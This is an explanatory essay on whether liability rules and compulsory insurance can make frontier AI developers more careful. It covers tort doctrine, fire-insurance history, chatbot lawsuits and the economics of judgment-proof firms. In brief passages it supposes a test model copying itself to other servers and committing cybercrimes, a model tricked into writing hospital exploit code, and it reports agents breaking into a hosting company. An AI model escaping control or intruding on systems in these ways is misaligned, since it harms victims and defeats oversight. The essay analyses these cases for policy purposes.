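# Liability and Insurance as Privately Funded Oversight of Frontier AI

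## What would it mean for liability and insurance to oversee AI developers?

Regulation by insurance is the idea that insurers, in protecting their own money, can make the firms they cover behave more safely. Some scholars and policymakers want to apply it to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The law would make these companies pay for the harm they cause and require them to carry insurance for that liability. Insurers would then do much of the checking that people usually expect of a government agency, and developers would pay for it through their premiums.

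### Torts and liability policies

Tort liability is the legal duty to compensate people one has wrongfully harmed, and private lawsuits enforce it. In the United States it is mostly state law, and judges developed most of it case by case (Congressional Research Service, *Introduction to Tort Law*, 2023). The usual form is negligence. To win, the injured person ordinarily has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty, that the defendant breached it (usually by taking less than reasonable care), that they suffered an injury the law recognises, and that the breach caused it. Proving causation requires showing both that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the connection was direct enough that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated it.

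Under strict liability, a defendant can be liable even if it took reasonable care. The best-known example is products liability, where someone hurt by a defective product can recover from the seller without showing that the seller was careless, but must still prove the defect.

The difference matters a good deal for AI. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a model still in testing copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. Under negligence, the victims would have to establish what a reasonable developer does to contain a model in testing, while the field's standards are still changing, and then show that this developer did less. Under strict liability for such escapes, they would only have to show that the model caused their losses.

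A developer facing either kind of claim can buy third-party liability insurance, which pays what the policyholder owes to others. Suppose the policy has a limit of $100 million, the most the insurer will pay, and a deductible of $5 million, which the developer pays first. The developer also pays a yearly premium. Technology companies commonly buy "errors and omissions" cover against claims that their product or service failed, and Trout puts its typical price at 0.3% to 3% of the limit, so this premium could be between $300,000 and $3 million. If a court awards victims $60 million, the developer pays $5 million and the insurer pays the other $55 million. If the award is $300 million, the insurer pays $100 million and the developer owes the remaining $200 million, which it may not be able to pay. If the policy has an exclusion for some kind of loss, such as harm involving biological weapons,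 the insurer pays nothing for that loss. The insurer may have passed part of the risk to a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers.

Trout cites some estimates that liability insurers make 90% of all payments to tort victims. So the debate about making AI developers liable is also about what their insurers will do.

### The chain of assumptions

The proposal works in four steps:

1. The law makes the developer liable for harm that its systems cause.
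2. The law also obliges the developer to insure against that liability.
3. An insurer, with its own capital at risk, inspects the developer, sets conditions for cover, and charges according to what it finds.
4. The developer takes more care, in order to keep its cover and lower its premium.

Insurance provides little oversight of AI developers unless they expect to pay for the harms they cause. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this point in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, which advised California on AI policy and seemed to treat insurance as useful by itself. A company that does not expect to pay for a harm has no reason to insure against it. Requiring it to buy a policy does not help, because the insurer does not expect to pay either, so the premium does not reflect the risk. Weil and Arnold note that companies could escape liability through gaps in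 existing law, a new "safe harbor" that shields them from suits, a federal statute that overrides state tort law, or underenforcement.

The main reason to make insurance compulsory is that a judgment-proof company, one with too few assets to pay the damages it could owe, gains little by insuring against debts it would never pay. Trout adds that optimistic and overconfident people tend to buy less insurance than they should, and that technology start-ups attract such people. A mandate also requires insurers willing to sell the coverage, and they dislike a fast-moving technology with almost no case law or loss data. If a policy excluded the danger that prompted the law, the developer would be formally insured but nobody would be watching that danger.

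Insurers sell protection against risk, but they also have reasons to reduce it. Once an insurer has sold a policy at a fixed price, it keeps more money if the client avoids losses. Safer clients also allow lower premiums, which attract more customers, and large companies often buy insurance partly for the safety advice that comes with it. To reduce risk, an insurer can refuse a client or demand particular safeguards during underwriting, the assessment it makes before deciding whether and on what terms to cover a risk. Later it can monitor the client, adjust the premium at renewal, and decline to pay if the client broke the terms. Some insurers also fund safety research or lobby for stricter public rules.

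These tools only work if the insurer can see how careful the client is and knows roughly which precautions help. Daniel Schwarcz, who teaches insurance law, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, doubt that insurers will meet these conditions. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, expect insurers to set premiums by a firm's size and industry, as they say most cyber insurers do. Such premiums can keep the insurer solvent, but spending on safety will not lower the client's bill. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that even a crude premium rises with how much a company deploys, and so slows the riskiest expansion. That seems right, but it would slow careful and careless developers alike.

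The amount at stake also affects how much attention an insurer pays to a policy. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share. This is insiders' testimony rather than a measurement, but one would expect an insurer to send its engineers where more money is at stake.

Finally, the developer has to respond to the insurer's incentives. At ordinary technology rates, the $100 million policy costs at most $3 million a year. A discount of a third would save at most $1 million, which is unlikely to persuade a developer to delay releasing a frontier model. The threat of losing cover altogether is much stronger, but only if the developer is not allowed to operate without it. Most of the pressure would therefore have to come from the legal obligation to insure and the insurer's conditions rather than the premium, unless the required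 limits and the rates are far higher than is usual for technology firms.

The company also has to respond by causing less harm, since it could instead cut its expected damages by making harm harder to prove. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, describe how lawyers supplied by cyber insurers sometimes keep an investigation's findings out of the record in case a plaintiff later obtains them. Trout, who is far more hopeful about insurers, calls this the most severe way for the scheme to fail. It is one reason he prefers strict liability, under which plaintiffs don't have to prove carelessness and a company therefore gains less by hiding evidence of it.

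All of this has to outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates, which is the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. A developer with a $100 million policy has $100 million less to lose. When insurers' preventive work exceeds this loss of caution, Trout calls the result a net regulatory effect. Whether insurance produces one is an empirical question, and the answer varies by kind of insurance.

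### Who pays for the inspectors

The developer pays for this oversight through its insurance premium, which covers expected claims as well as the engineers who inspect the developer, the analysts who model possible accidents, and any research the insurer funds. Some of the cost will reach customers through higher prices. The public still pays for courts and for the state officials who supervise insurers, and it may well bear the cost of damage that exceeds the cover. "Privately funded" therefore refers to the monitoring, which would cost the public budget little.

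Private oversight can be attractive where an agency has neither the money nor the staff to examine frontier models itself. The general argument is older than the AI debate. In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), Ben-Shahar and Logue say that regulators need information to set a standard, check whether anyone meets it, and fix the penalty. They argue that in various areas private insurers are better than government at collecting and using that information. Their shorter version for the Cato Institute adds that government regulators are not paid for performance. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, adds that insurers can move faster than government, whose rules for AI may be obsolete soon after they take effect. (Dattani and Kvist founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that develops standards and audits for AI insurance, and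 Trout works there, so all three have a commercial interest in the argument.) In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout predicted that insurers' regulation of catastrophic AI risk would be effective, "possibly more effective than what public institutions are currently capable of."

Private funding also affects which risks get examined, because an insurer measures risk by what it might have to pay. Trout counts it as an advantage that insurers will stop spending on a risk that turns out to be negligible. But they also won't spend premiums on inspecting for harm that exceeds the policy limit, is excluded from the policy, or falls outside tort law, because such harm costs them nothing.

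### The fire insurers

Advocates often cite fire insurance as a precedent. American cities burned frequently in the nineteenth century, and 75 insurance companies formed the National Board of Fire Underwriters in 1866. The board first tried to set common prices. *Fire Insurance in the United States* (Baranoff, 2008) recounts how this failed twice. By 1870 the members were competing on price again, and a second attempt collapsed in the downturn after 1873, when local agents, who were used to setting their own rates, resisted central control. In 1877 the board left prices to local groups of agents and turned to fire prevention and statistics. The local groups inspected buildings and drew up detailed rating charts. Some charged owners more for defects, such as missing fire doors, and less for improvements, an early form of the pricing step in the AI proposal.

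Insurers then had to deal with electricity. *Insurance for Physical Climate Risk Management* (Crawford and Goh, 2025) reports that the companies asked to insure the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago, with its miles of new wiring, considered refusing. They instead hired a young engineer, William Henry Merrill, to inspect it, and the fair ran without a major electrical fire. The next year Merrill opened a testing laboratory above a fire patrol station, with two employees, $350 of equipment and modest support from two regional underwriters' organisations (UL Research Institutes, *Our History*). This became Underwriters Laboratories, whose "UL" mark still appears on electrical goods. In 1895 it ran seventy-five tests on a budget of $3,000. By 1916 it had $300,000 a year, with the National Board as its key backer and manufacturers paying fees to have their products certified.

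The board published an electrical code in 1897 and a model building code in 1905. After a fire in Baltimore in 1904 cost insurers some $30 million, it set up a committee to examine conditions in fifty-five large cities. The committee's work cost the board's members $183,635. Crawford and Goh write that within eighteen months of the committee's first report, forty-three of the cities had spent a total of $5 million on their fire defences.

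This is good evidence that insurers with enough to lose will pay for inspection, testing and standards. It is weaker evidence of how many fires they prevented, since there is no comparison with similar cities that the insurers left alone. A Richmond Fed article on the economic history of these fires also quotes a moral hazard objection from the time. The zoologist Maynard Metcalf charged in 1916 that private fire insurance "has removed the individual motive for fire prevention."

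The details also complicate the lesson for AI. Insurers paid to inspect the cities, but the cities paid for the improvements, and enforcement relied on public authority because the model building code bound builders only where a municipality adopted it. The insurers also acted together. By 1875 the National Board represented over 90% of American insurance premiums, and the local groups were price-fixing cartels. If one insurer had paid for a laboratory alone, much of the benefit would have gone to its rivals. Fire insurance also differs from liability insurance in that it mostly pays owners for the loss of their own buildings, whereas liability insurance pays for harm to strangers. Trout notes that moral hazard is typically worse with liability cover, because someone who might be hurt personally has a reason to be careful whatever the policy pays.

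### Paying victims and preventing harm

Tort law is meant to compensate the injured and deter future injuries, and sometimes to punish. Insurance does not necessarily both compensate and deter, though people often speak as if it does.

Compensation can improve without effective prevention, as two great city fires show. The Chicago fire of 1871 bankrupted 68 of the roughly 200 insurers doing business in the city, and policyholders recovered only about 40% of what they were owed. After the San Francisco earthquake and fire of 1906, they recovered around 90%. Baranoff credits the higher, steadier prices that insurers had by then learned to set together, which counted rare disasters as a long-term cost. But the San Francisco fire still burned for three days and destroyed more than 500 blocks. Prevention can also improve without compensation. When a city improved its fire defences, an owner with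 no policy was safer but would still have received nothing if the house burned.

A modern case is the American Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which draws mainly on a fixed tax per barrel of oil, so careful and reckless companies pay the same rate. Trout thinks such funds create more moral hazard than any other form of insurance and are tolerable only alongside strict regulation, though they make money available to victims.

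A law that required frontier AI developers to carry very large insurance policies, but let insurers price them by company revenue, would probably compensate victims well while changing little about how developers operate. If the law instead required a policy of only $100 million with demanding safety conditions attached, it could make a disaster less likely but leave the victims of a $10 billion one almost entirely unpaid.

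### Who argues for what

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil thinks liability should be the centrepiece of AI governance, but he concedes in a piece for the Institute for Law & AI that liability alone will not produce public goods such as safety research. Cristian Trout expects insurers to act as effective private regulators of catastrophic risk, provided the government shapes the market, if necessary by making cover compulsory. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to do more to limit their clients' liability than to limit their clients' risk, and want public rules that require audits, tests and incident reports before harm occurs.

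The last two positions are closer than the titles of their articles suggest. Like Schwarcz and Wolff, Trout thinks this market will not work well without public intervention, and he welcomes California's 2025 law requiring large developers to report on their safeguards. He disagrees with them mainly about whether an insurer with a lot of its own money at risk would learn to tell a careful AI developer from a careless one.

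## What harm can AI developers be made to pay for?

A liability insurer pays for settlements as well as court awards, and usually for the client's lawyers too, so even a weak claim costs it money. An insurer would therefore decide what to charge a frontier developer, and what is worth inspecting, based on which lawsuits have a chance of succeeding. American courts have decided very little about this for AI, so most of the answer has to come from older tort law.

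### The available claims

An AI system can cause harm because it is not good enough at its task, because it pursues goals its user does not share, or because a user tells it to do harm. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, expect developers and providers to bear most of the liability for incompetent and misaligned systems. A user who misuses a system is liable for the harm. But a terrorist or a ransomware gang usually can't be made to pay damages, so the victims will seek compensation from the developer.

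Plaintiffs could sue for negligence or product liability. A product can be defective in how the individual item was made, in its design, or in its warnings and instructions. Copies of a model are identical, so suits against developers are about design and warnings. Many states require the plaintiff to point to a practical safer design, while some ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. The safer-design test makes these cases much like negligence cases, because both sides end up arguing about what a sensible designer would have done.

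The doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities does not require a defect. Someone who blasts rock with dynamite must pay for injuries from flying rubble, however careful they were, because blasting is uncommon and remains risky even when done carefully. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that courts should treat the creation of powerful AI systems that we do not understand the same way. Writing before the chatbot rulings of 2025, he thought negligence was the only route clearly open to plaintiffs.

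### A cyberattack on strangers

Suppose a criminal tricks a publicly available model into finding a flaw in a hospital's software and writing the code to exploit it. The attack shuts the hospital for four days. The hospital loses $20 million in revenue, and a patient dies because the ambulance has to drive to another town. The criminal is abroad and has no assets a court can reach. The hospital and the patient's family both sue the developer for negligence.

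The plaintiffs first have to establish that the developer owed them a duty. Negligence law imposes a general duty to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable physical injury. This helps the family more than the hospital, because American courts usually refuse to award strangers negligence damages for purely financial losses, though the exceptions vary by state. The developer will also argue that it had no duty to control what a criminal does. The plaintiffs' best answer is that they are suing over the developer's own conduct in supplying a tool with poor safeguards.

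Breach is harder to prove. If a developer does all the standard safety training and testing before release, Weil thinks a court is unlikely to hold it liable when someone gets around the safeguards, even if its engineers knew the safeguards probably wouldn't hold. He compares this to a car accident, where the court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk to other road users. Similarly, a court would probably not ask whether the developer should have released such a model at all. The family needs to point to a particular omission, such as a filter that competitors used and this developer didn't, or an alert about the criminal's account that nobody read. A court can find that a whole industry's habits are careless, but that case is harder to win.

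The plaintiffs must then show that the omission made a difference. If the criminal could have got the same code from another company's model, or written it unaided, the missing filter did not cause the harm. A more basic problem, Schwarcz and Wolff point out, is that the victim of such an attack may never learn that AI was involved. The developer may hold logs that would prove it, but the hospital cannot demand them from a company it has no reason to suspect.

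Finally, the criminal's intervening act may defeat the claim. Courts once tended to treat a deliberate crime as breaking the causal chain between the defendant's carelessness and the injury. Many now ask whether the risk of such a crime was what made the defendant's conduct careless. That should help the family here. Frontier developers test their models for misuse in cyberattacks and publish the results, so a developer can hardly call such an attack unforeseeable, although the same tests are evidence that it took care.

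Under product liability, the family would not have to prove that the developer was careless. They would have to persuade the court that the model is a product. They would probably also have to show that a safer design would have stopped the criminal while remaining useful to security staff, who ask very similar questions. If the court treated frontier AI as abnormally dangerous, the family would not have to argue about design either. Under any of these theories, they would still have to prove that this model contributed to the attack.

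So the family has an arguable case and the hospital has a weak one, even though the hospital suffered most of the financial loss. An insurer pricing the developer's policy would therefore count only a fraction of the damage such attacks cause.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Courts have traditionally treated software as a service, which puts it outside product liability. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) describe a departure from that view in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother sued the maker of the Character.AI chatbot app over her son's suicide, and the company argued that it provided a service. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed her product liability claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product so far as the claims concerned defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product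 Under Strict Liability Law*).

The distinction between design and expression matters well beyond the case. A missing age check is clearly a matter of design and a chatbot's opinion is clearly expression, but working attack code is harder to classify. The hospital's lawyers would argue that the defect was the missing safeguard, while the developer's lawyers would argue that the complaint is really about information.

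The parties to *Garcia* and four related suits settled in principle in January 2026, on confidential terms and without admitting liability, according to OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* (2026), so no jury will decide the case. The judge had ruled only that the claims could proceed, and a trial judge's rulings do not bind other courts. Similarly, in a 2023 tentative ruling, *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc*, a California judge let a product claim over the Uber app proceed because, at that stage, she had to accept the allegation that the app was a product. She also noted that written trial-court rulings set no precedent.

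OpenAI now faces the largest group of cases. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve suits alleging that ChatGPT reinforced users' delusions or encouraged suicide, the National Law Review reports. Private plaintiffs filed four more in San Francisco in October, the same week that eight state attorneys general sued the company. Florida had sued in June. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Iowa adds a separate count over the company's testing of autonomous agents. State suits of this kind often seek civil penalties, which many liability policies exclude, so they may put pressure on a developer even if its insurer pays little.

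The suits over shootings are most like the hospital example, because in both a criminal directly harms the victims. In three cases about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a product and that the company isn't liable when someone makes criminal use of factual information (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). A victim's widow has replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct.

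Another group of suits concerns the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which eight people died. OpenAI asked federal courts on December 7 to dismiss these suits. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), a summary of TechCrunch's reporting, describes OpenAI's main argument, which is that a chatbot company does not have the special duty to warn that a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens an identifiable person. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Those figures are good evidence of care in how the model responded, but they could also help the plaintiffs, since so many refusals to one user may have given the company some reason to look at her account.

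In November, advocacy groups sued five AI companies in California over risks to public health and computer systems, asking the court to halt the development of new models (Dino (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies*). A liability policy pays damages, but it can't replace a model that a judge has forbidden the company to build.

### What legislators have changed

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, and it would have allowed the attorney general to sue those that did not. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, described the change as a move from liability to transparency. Schwarcz and Wolff note that SB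 53 limits penalties to $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

SB 53's cap on penalties does not limit what victims can recover in tort. The law may help them a little, because if a developer publishes a safety plan and then ignores it, plaintiffs can point to the specific omission that a negligence suit needs.

Some bills in Congress would expand AI developers' liability, and others would limit it. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would class AI systems as products and let people sue over defects under federal law. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would override state tort law to protect developers that publish specified technical documents. They would be immune from many suits over errors that arise when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their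 systems. Any bill that has not passed lapses when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will then control both houses. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists AI companies among the targets of investigations that lawmakers have promised, but lawmakers who agree to investigate the companies may still disagree about who should pay for harm.

The European Union has gone further on product liability but has retreated on other liability rules for AI. In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier for victims to prove fault. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October, and that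 Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, answered that the EU's AI Act was already a full rulebook.

The new Product Liability Directive is still in place, and member states must write it into national law by December 9, 2026. It covers products that reach the market after that date, including software. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people even if it was not at fault, but not for money they lose. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. A third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the maker's liability.

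If the hospital had been in Lyon, the patient's family would have had a stronger case. They would still need evidence pointing to a defect, but the developer could not avoid liability by blaming the criminal. The hospital would get nothing under the directive, which compensates only individuals.

The directive may also miss harm that a model causes during testing, before it goes on the market. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes how recent incidents with AI agents have made this question more pressing. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, wants a liability act that covers testing and development.

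### Strict liability or negligence?

In a 2024 letter about SB 1047, quoted by Weil, Anthropic described the liability it would accept. A developer would share liability for a catastrophe if its safety protocol fell short of best practice or relevant standards and this helped cause the catastrophe, even if someone downstream also partly caused the harm. Under this proposal, a developer could not escape liability by arguing that a criminal's act intervened, but the standard would still be much like negligence.

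OpenAI's position on liability depends on the type of harm. Its lawyers say that it owes no duty to the victims of shootings. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has since suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. The two positions are compatible, since there is no criminal to blame when an agent attacks on its own.

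Weil objects to Anthropic's standard because nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI safe, so a developer can follow every best practice and still release something very dangerous. Sometimes the right decision is to hold a model back until the methods improve, but a developer has little reason to do that if following current practice protects it from liability. He also argues that developers know more about their systems than any regulator does, and that they will use this knowledge if they have to pay for all the harm they cause. He responds to the complaint that this would slow innovation by arguing that if a model's benefits exceed its harms, the developer and its customers can afford to pay for the harms and carry on.

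That reply assumes that developers and their customers collect most of the benefits, and the case for negligence is strongest when they don't. Suppose a model helps a thousand hospitals fix their software and helps one criminal break into another. The developer earns a modest subscription from each hospital, but much of the benefit goes to patients, who pay the developer nothing. If the developer must pay for all the harm from the attack, it may withdraw a service that does far more good than harm. Under negligence, it isn't liable for the attack if it took reasonable care, so it can keep offering the service. How often full liability would end a beneficial service is an empirical question. It probably happens less with catastrophic risks, where one attack could do more harm than fixing many hospitals' software does good.

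The law professor Mark Geistfeld makes a different objection in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*. He argues that the many tort scholars who favour strict liability for AI leave out the cost of insurance. They favour it because opaque systems make carelessness and defects hard to prove. Suppose a faulty AI product injures someone who then needs $50,000 of treatment, which their health insurance would cover anyway. If the seller is strictly liable, its liability insurance covers the same injury, and the seller passes the premium on in the price. The customer then pays for two policies against one loss. Strict liability makes people worse off if the extra safety it produces is worth less to them than this extra cost.

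The argument works well for chatbots and household products, whose victims are mostly customers. It is weaker in the hospital case, because the patient who died may never have bought anything from the developer, and so may never have paid the higher price. Health insurance also doesn't replace a parent's lost income. Geistfeld's comparison also depends on how much safety strict liability would add, which nobody has measured for AI.

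Some advocates of strict liability, such as Weil and colleagues, recommend it for only a subset of AI harms. They would consider lighter rules for technologies that have proved safe, as self-driving cars may in future. (Three of the seven authors worked for a Japanese insurance group, which could gain from new demand for cover.) This selective approach seems sensible, with strict liability where the victims are strangers and best practice is immature, and negligence or ordinary product liability where users can see the risk and choose whether to take it.

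### Harm without a plaintiff

Tort law doesn't cover some harms, whichever liability standard applies. Weil thinks no one would be entitled to sue if AI systems spread misinformation before an election, because the damage would fall on millions of people, none of whom could show a personal injury that a court would recognise. Institutions that bear scattered costs on others' behalf also fare badly in court. In November 2026 a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts over the effect of social media on children's mental health (Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*).

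A developer can also increase the overall risk without directly harming anyone. In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil gives the example of a company that publishes details of its model and training. This helps lagging rivals catch up, the leaders speed up in response, and one of these companies carelessly releases a model that causes harm. The victims could sue that company, but realistically not the one that published the details.

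In other cases the victim is obvious but the cause can't be traced. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, imagines a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open American model. If the chatbot gives someone dangerous advice, the local company is a fairly clear defendant, but the American developer's responsibility is unsettled. The fault might lie in the original model, in the local company's changes, or in how they interact. Even under strict liability, the plaintiff has to show whose system caused the harm. Europe's presumptions help only after the victim has identified a product as the likely cause.

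This affects what a liability insurer would choose to inspect. If a chatbot encourages a user's suicide, the family may find the conversation on the user's phone, and a lawyer can read it to a jury. But if a model helps an anonymous gang attack a hospital, quite possibly nobody outside the developer can find out that it did. An insurer guided by its expected claims would therefore check the suicide safeguards first.

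## When does compulsory insurance make a firm more careful?

Even victims who can prove their case can't collect more than the company has. Once damages exceed a company's assets, it loses the same amount however high they go, so it has too little reason to prevent the worst accidents. Compulsory insurance can correct this or make the company more careless, depending mostly on whether the insurer can tell how careful the company is.

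### The judgment-proof problem in numbers

Imagine a firm with $200 million in assets. Each year it has a 1 in 100 chance of causing $2 billion of harm, for which it would be fully liable, so the expected harm is $20 million a year. The firm could halve that chance by spending $4 million a year on a precaution. This would reduce the expected harm by $10 million a year, so the precaution is worth its cost to society.

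The precaution isn't worth taking for the firm. The firm can lose at most its $200 million, so its own expected loss is $2 million a year, and the precaution would save it only $1 million.

Now suppose the law requires the firm to carry $2 billion of liability insurance, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay in claims. The premium is $20 million without the precaution and $10 million with it, so the firm spends $4 million on the precaution to save $10 million in premiums. It has no more assets at risk than before, but as Trout explains, the premium makes it pay for expected losses earlier and spreads the payments over time.

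If the insurer can't tell whether the firm took the precaution, it has to charge the same premium either way, so the firm would spend $4 million and save nothing. The firm also loses the $1 million incentive it had when it was uninsured, because the insurer now bears the whole loss. This is moral hazard, and it affects the firm's decisions about cheaper precautions. An uninsured firm would pay $500,000 to halve its risk, but a fully insured firm would not if its premium were the same regardless of care.

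Real insurers fall somewhere between these extremes. In this example the insurer doesn't have to be very accurate, since the firm will take the precaution as long as the premium falls by more than $4 million, or 40% of the true reduction in risk. The policy limit matters too. If the law required only $100 million of cover, the precaution would cut the premium by $500,000 and the expected loss on the firm's own $200 million by $1 million. That total saving of $1.5 million would be too small to justify the precaution, so the firm would decline it. The precaution would pay for itself only if the limit were above $600 million.

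A premium this large could also force the firm to close. If the business earns less than $14 million a year before paying for insurance and the precaution, it can't afford to operate. As with strict liability, that is a bad result if much of the benefit from the firm's work goes to people who don't pay for it.

Trout cites studies of environmental liability that found strong evidence of this problem, and one of them found that compulsory insurance helped.

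### Asset rules, and a subsidy for care

A legislature could instead require the firm to own $2 billion. The economist Steven Shavell compared the two remedies in a 2005 paper. Under an asset rule, the firm bears the whole loss, so the precaution saves it $10 million and no inspection is needed. But a firm with $200 million can't meet the rule and has to leave the business, even if its product is worth far more than the harm it risks. With insurance, the same firm could stay in business for $14 million a year.

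Trout finds that the theory favors different rules depending on what the firm can control. Shavell's work suggests that asset rules may be better where the firm mainly affects how likely an accident is. Later work by Chulyoung Kim and Paul Koh suggests that insurance may be better where the firm mainly affects how bad the accident is. If the firm in the example could limit a $2 billion disaster to $1 billion, it would gain nothing, because it would lose everything either way. An insurer covering the full amount would save $1 billion. AI developers can affect both the likelihood and the size of an accident. Testing a model before release makes an accident less likely, and being able to shut the model down quickly makes an accident smaller.

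Having few assets can make a firm less careful, but it can also subsidise the firm's spending on safety, as the economist T. Randolph Beard pointed out in 1990. If a disaster bankrupts the firm, the victims would otherwise have received any money it had already spent on safety. In theory, a firm with few assets could even spend too much on safety.

However, the subsidy covers only a share of the spending equal to the chance of ruin. After taking the precaution, the firm in the example has a 1 in 200 chance of disaster, so the $4 million precaution costs it $3.98 million in expectation. If that chance were 1 in 4, the expected cost would be $3 million. Shavell noted that the effect matters less for rarer harms, so it offers little reassurance about AI catastrophes unless they are likely. It also applies only to spending that makes accidents less likely, not to spending that makes them smaller.

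### What the insurer's tools can do

Pricing works best when accidents are frequent. American states made employers liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, and insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into the factories. A big factory had injuries every year, so an insurer could see from the claims whether the factory was getting safer. Injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. Trout gives the insurers a good deal of credit for this, though their share is hard to know because technology was improving too.

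When disasters are rare, an insurer can learn almost nothing from past claims about how careful a firm is. The firm in the example has a 90% chance of going ten years without a disaster if it skips the precaution, and a 95% chance if it takes it. An insurer that waits for claims data will find out much too late whether its client takes the precaution, so it has to check the precautions directly.

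Deductibles don't help much either, because a deductible can't usefully exceed what the firm can pay. In the example, a deductible of $200 million would only restore the $1 million incentive the firm had before it was insured.

Making the precaution a condition of cover is more promising. The insurer only needs to be fairly sure that the precaution is worth its cost, without knowing whether it cuts the risk by a half or a third. It also has to check that the client has taken the precaution, and to do so before an accident. If the insurer only threatens to refuse payment afterwards, a firm that would go bankrupt still loses at most its $200 million, so it has no more reason to be careful than if it were uninsured. The refusal would mainly hurt the victims.

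An insurer's threat to refuse to cover a firm at the outset is stronger where insurance is compulsory, but an insurer that refuses loses the premium, and a rival may cover the firm instead.

Insurers can also pay for research. American car insurers funded crash-safety ratings and lobbied for rules requiring airbags. Trout adds that insurers have reason to invest in better headlight design. He also notes that insurers must hold extra capital against volatile losses, so they gain from making losses more predictable as well as smaller.

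### The dispute over regulation by insurance

Ben-Shahar and Logue think insurers often gather and use information better than government does, and they compare insurers with courts as well as regulators. Like a court, an insurer settling a claim has to verify the harm and decide who caused it. If insurers already do the work of courts and regulators to make money, the government may not need to repeat it.

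*The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) is the main reply, by the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz (the same Schwarcz who later wrote about AI with Wolff). They accept that insurers sometimes reduce harm, but Trout cites them for the many cases in which insurers did not. Some insurers failed to control moral hazard or to cooperate with one another, and some charged too little to win customers. Others encouraged clients to tick boxes or hide information, which reduced the clients' liability without making anyone safer.

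Whether compulsory insurance makes a firm more careful depends mainly on whether preventing harm is the most profitable option for its insurer, and it may not be. An insurer that collects $20 million a year from a dangerous client and expects to pay out slightly less already makes a profit. It could make more by spending $1 million to discover a precaution that reduces the client's expected losses, since it could then offer a much lower premium and still profit. But its rivals can see what the client is now doing and offer the same low premium without having paid for the discovery. So although insurers can gain from preventing losses, each has a reason to leave the research to somebody else.

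I don't think a longer list of examples on either side would settle how often one reason beats the other.

Trout concedes that both camps, himself included, had mostly been collecting cases, and he proposes a test to replace them.

### Trout's two-step test

The first step is to ask what stops a firm from taking enough care when it has no insurance. If nothing does, insurance can't improve matters and will probably make them worse. Thin assets are one possible cause. Others are competition, overconfidence, managers who care mostly about this year's profits, and the hope that the government will rescue the firm. The second step is to ask whether insurers are able and willing to correct these problems, and by enough to outweigh the moral hazard they create. (Trout says that he finished this research before he joined his present employer, the AI insurance start-up, and that it did not fund the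 work.)

The effect of compulsory insurance depends heavily on whether the likely victims are the firm's own customers. Customers can avoid a product they know is dangerous, so the market already gives the firm some reason to be careful. In theory, firms tend to take too little care when buyers can't judge safety, but in some models firms selling similar products compete so hard on safety that they take too much. Either way, Trout sees less for insurers to add when the victims are customers, apart from helping firms prove that their products are safe, funding shared research and protecting an industry's reputation.

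People who aren't a firm's customers can't protect themselves by switching to another firm, so Trout expects insurers to be most useful against rare catastrophes that hurt these people. He doesn't estimate how much insurers would help.

### What distorts care at AI developers

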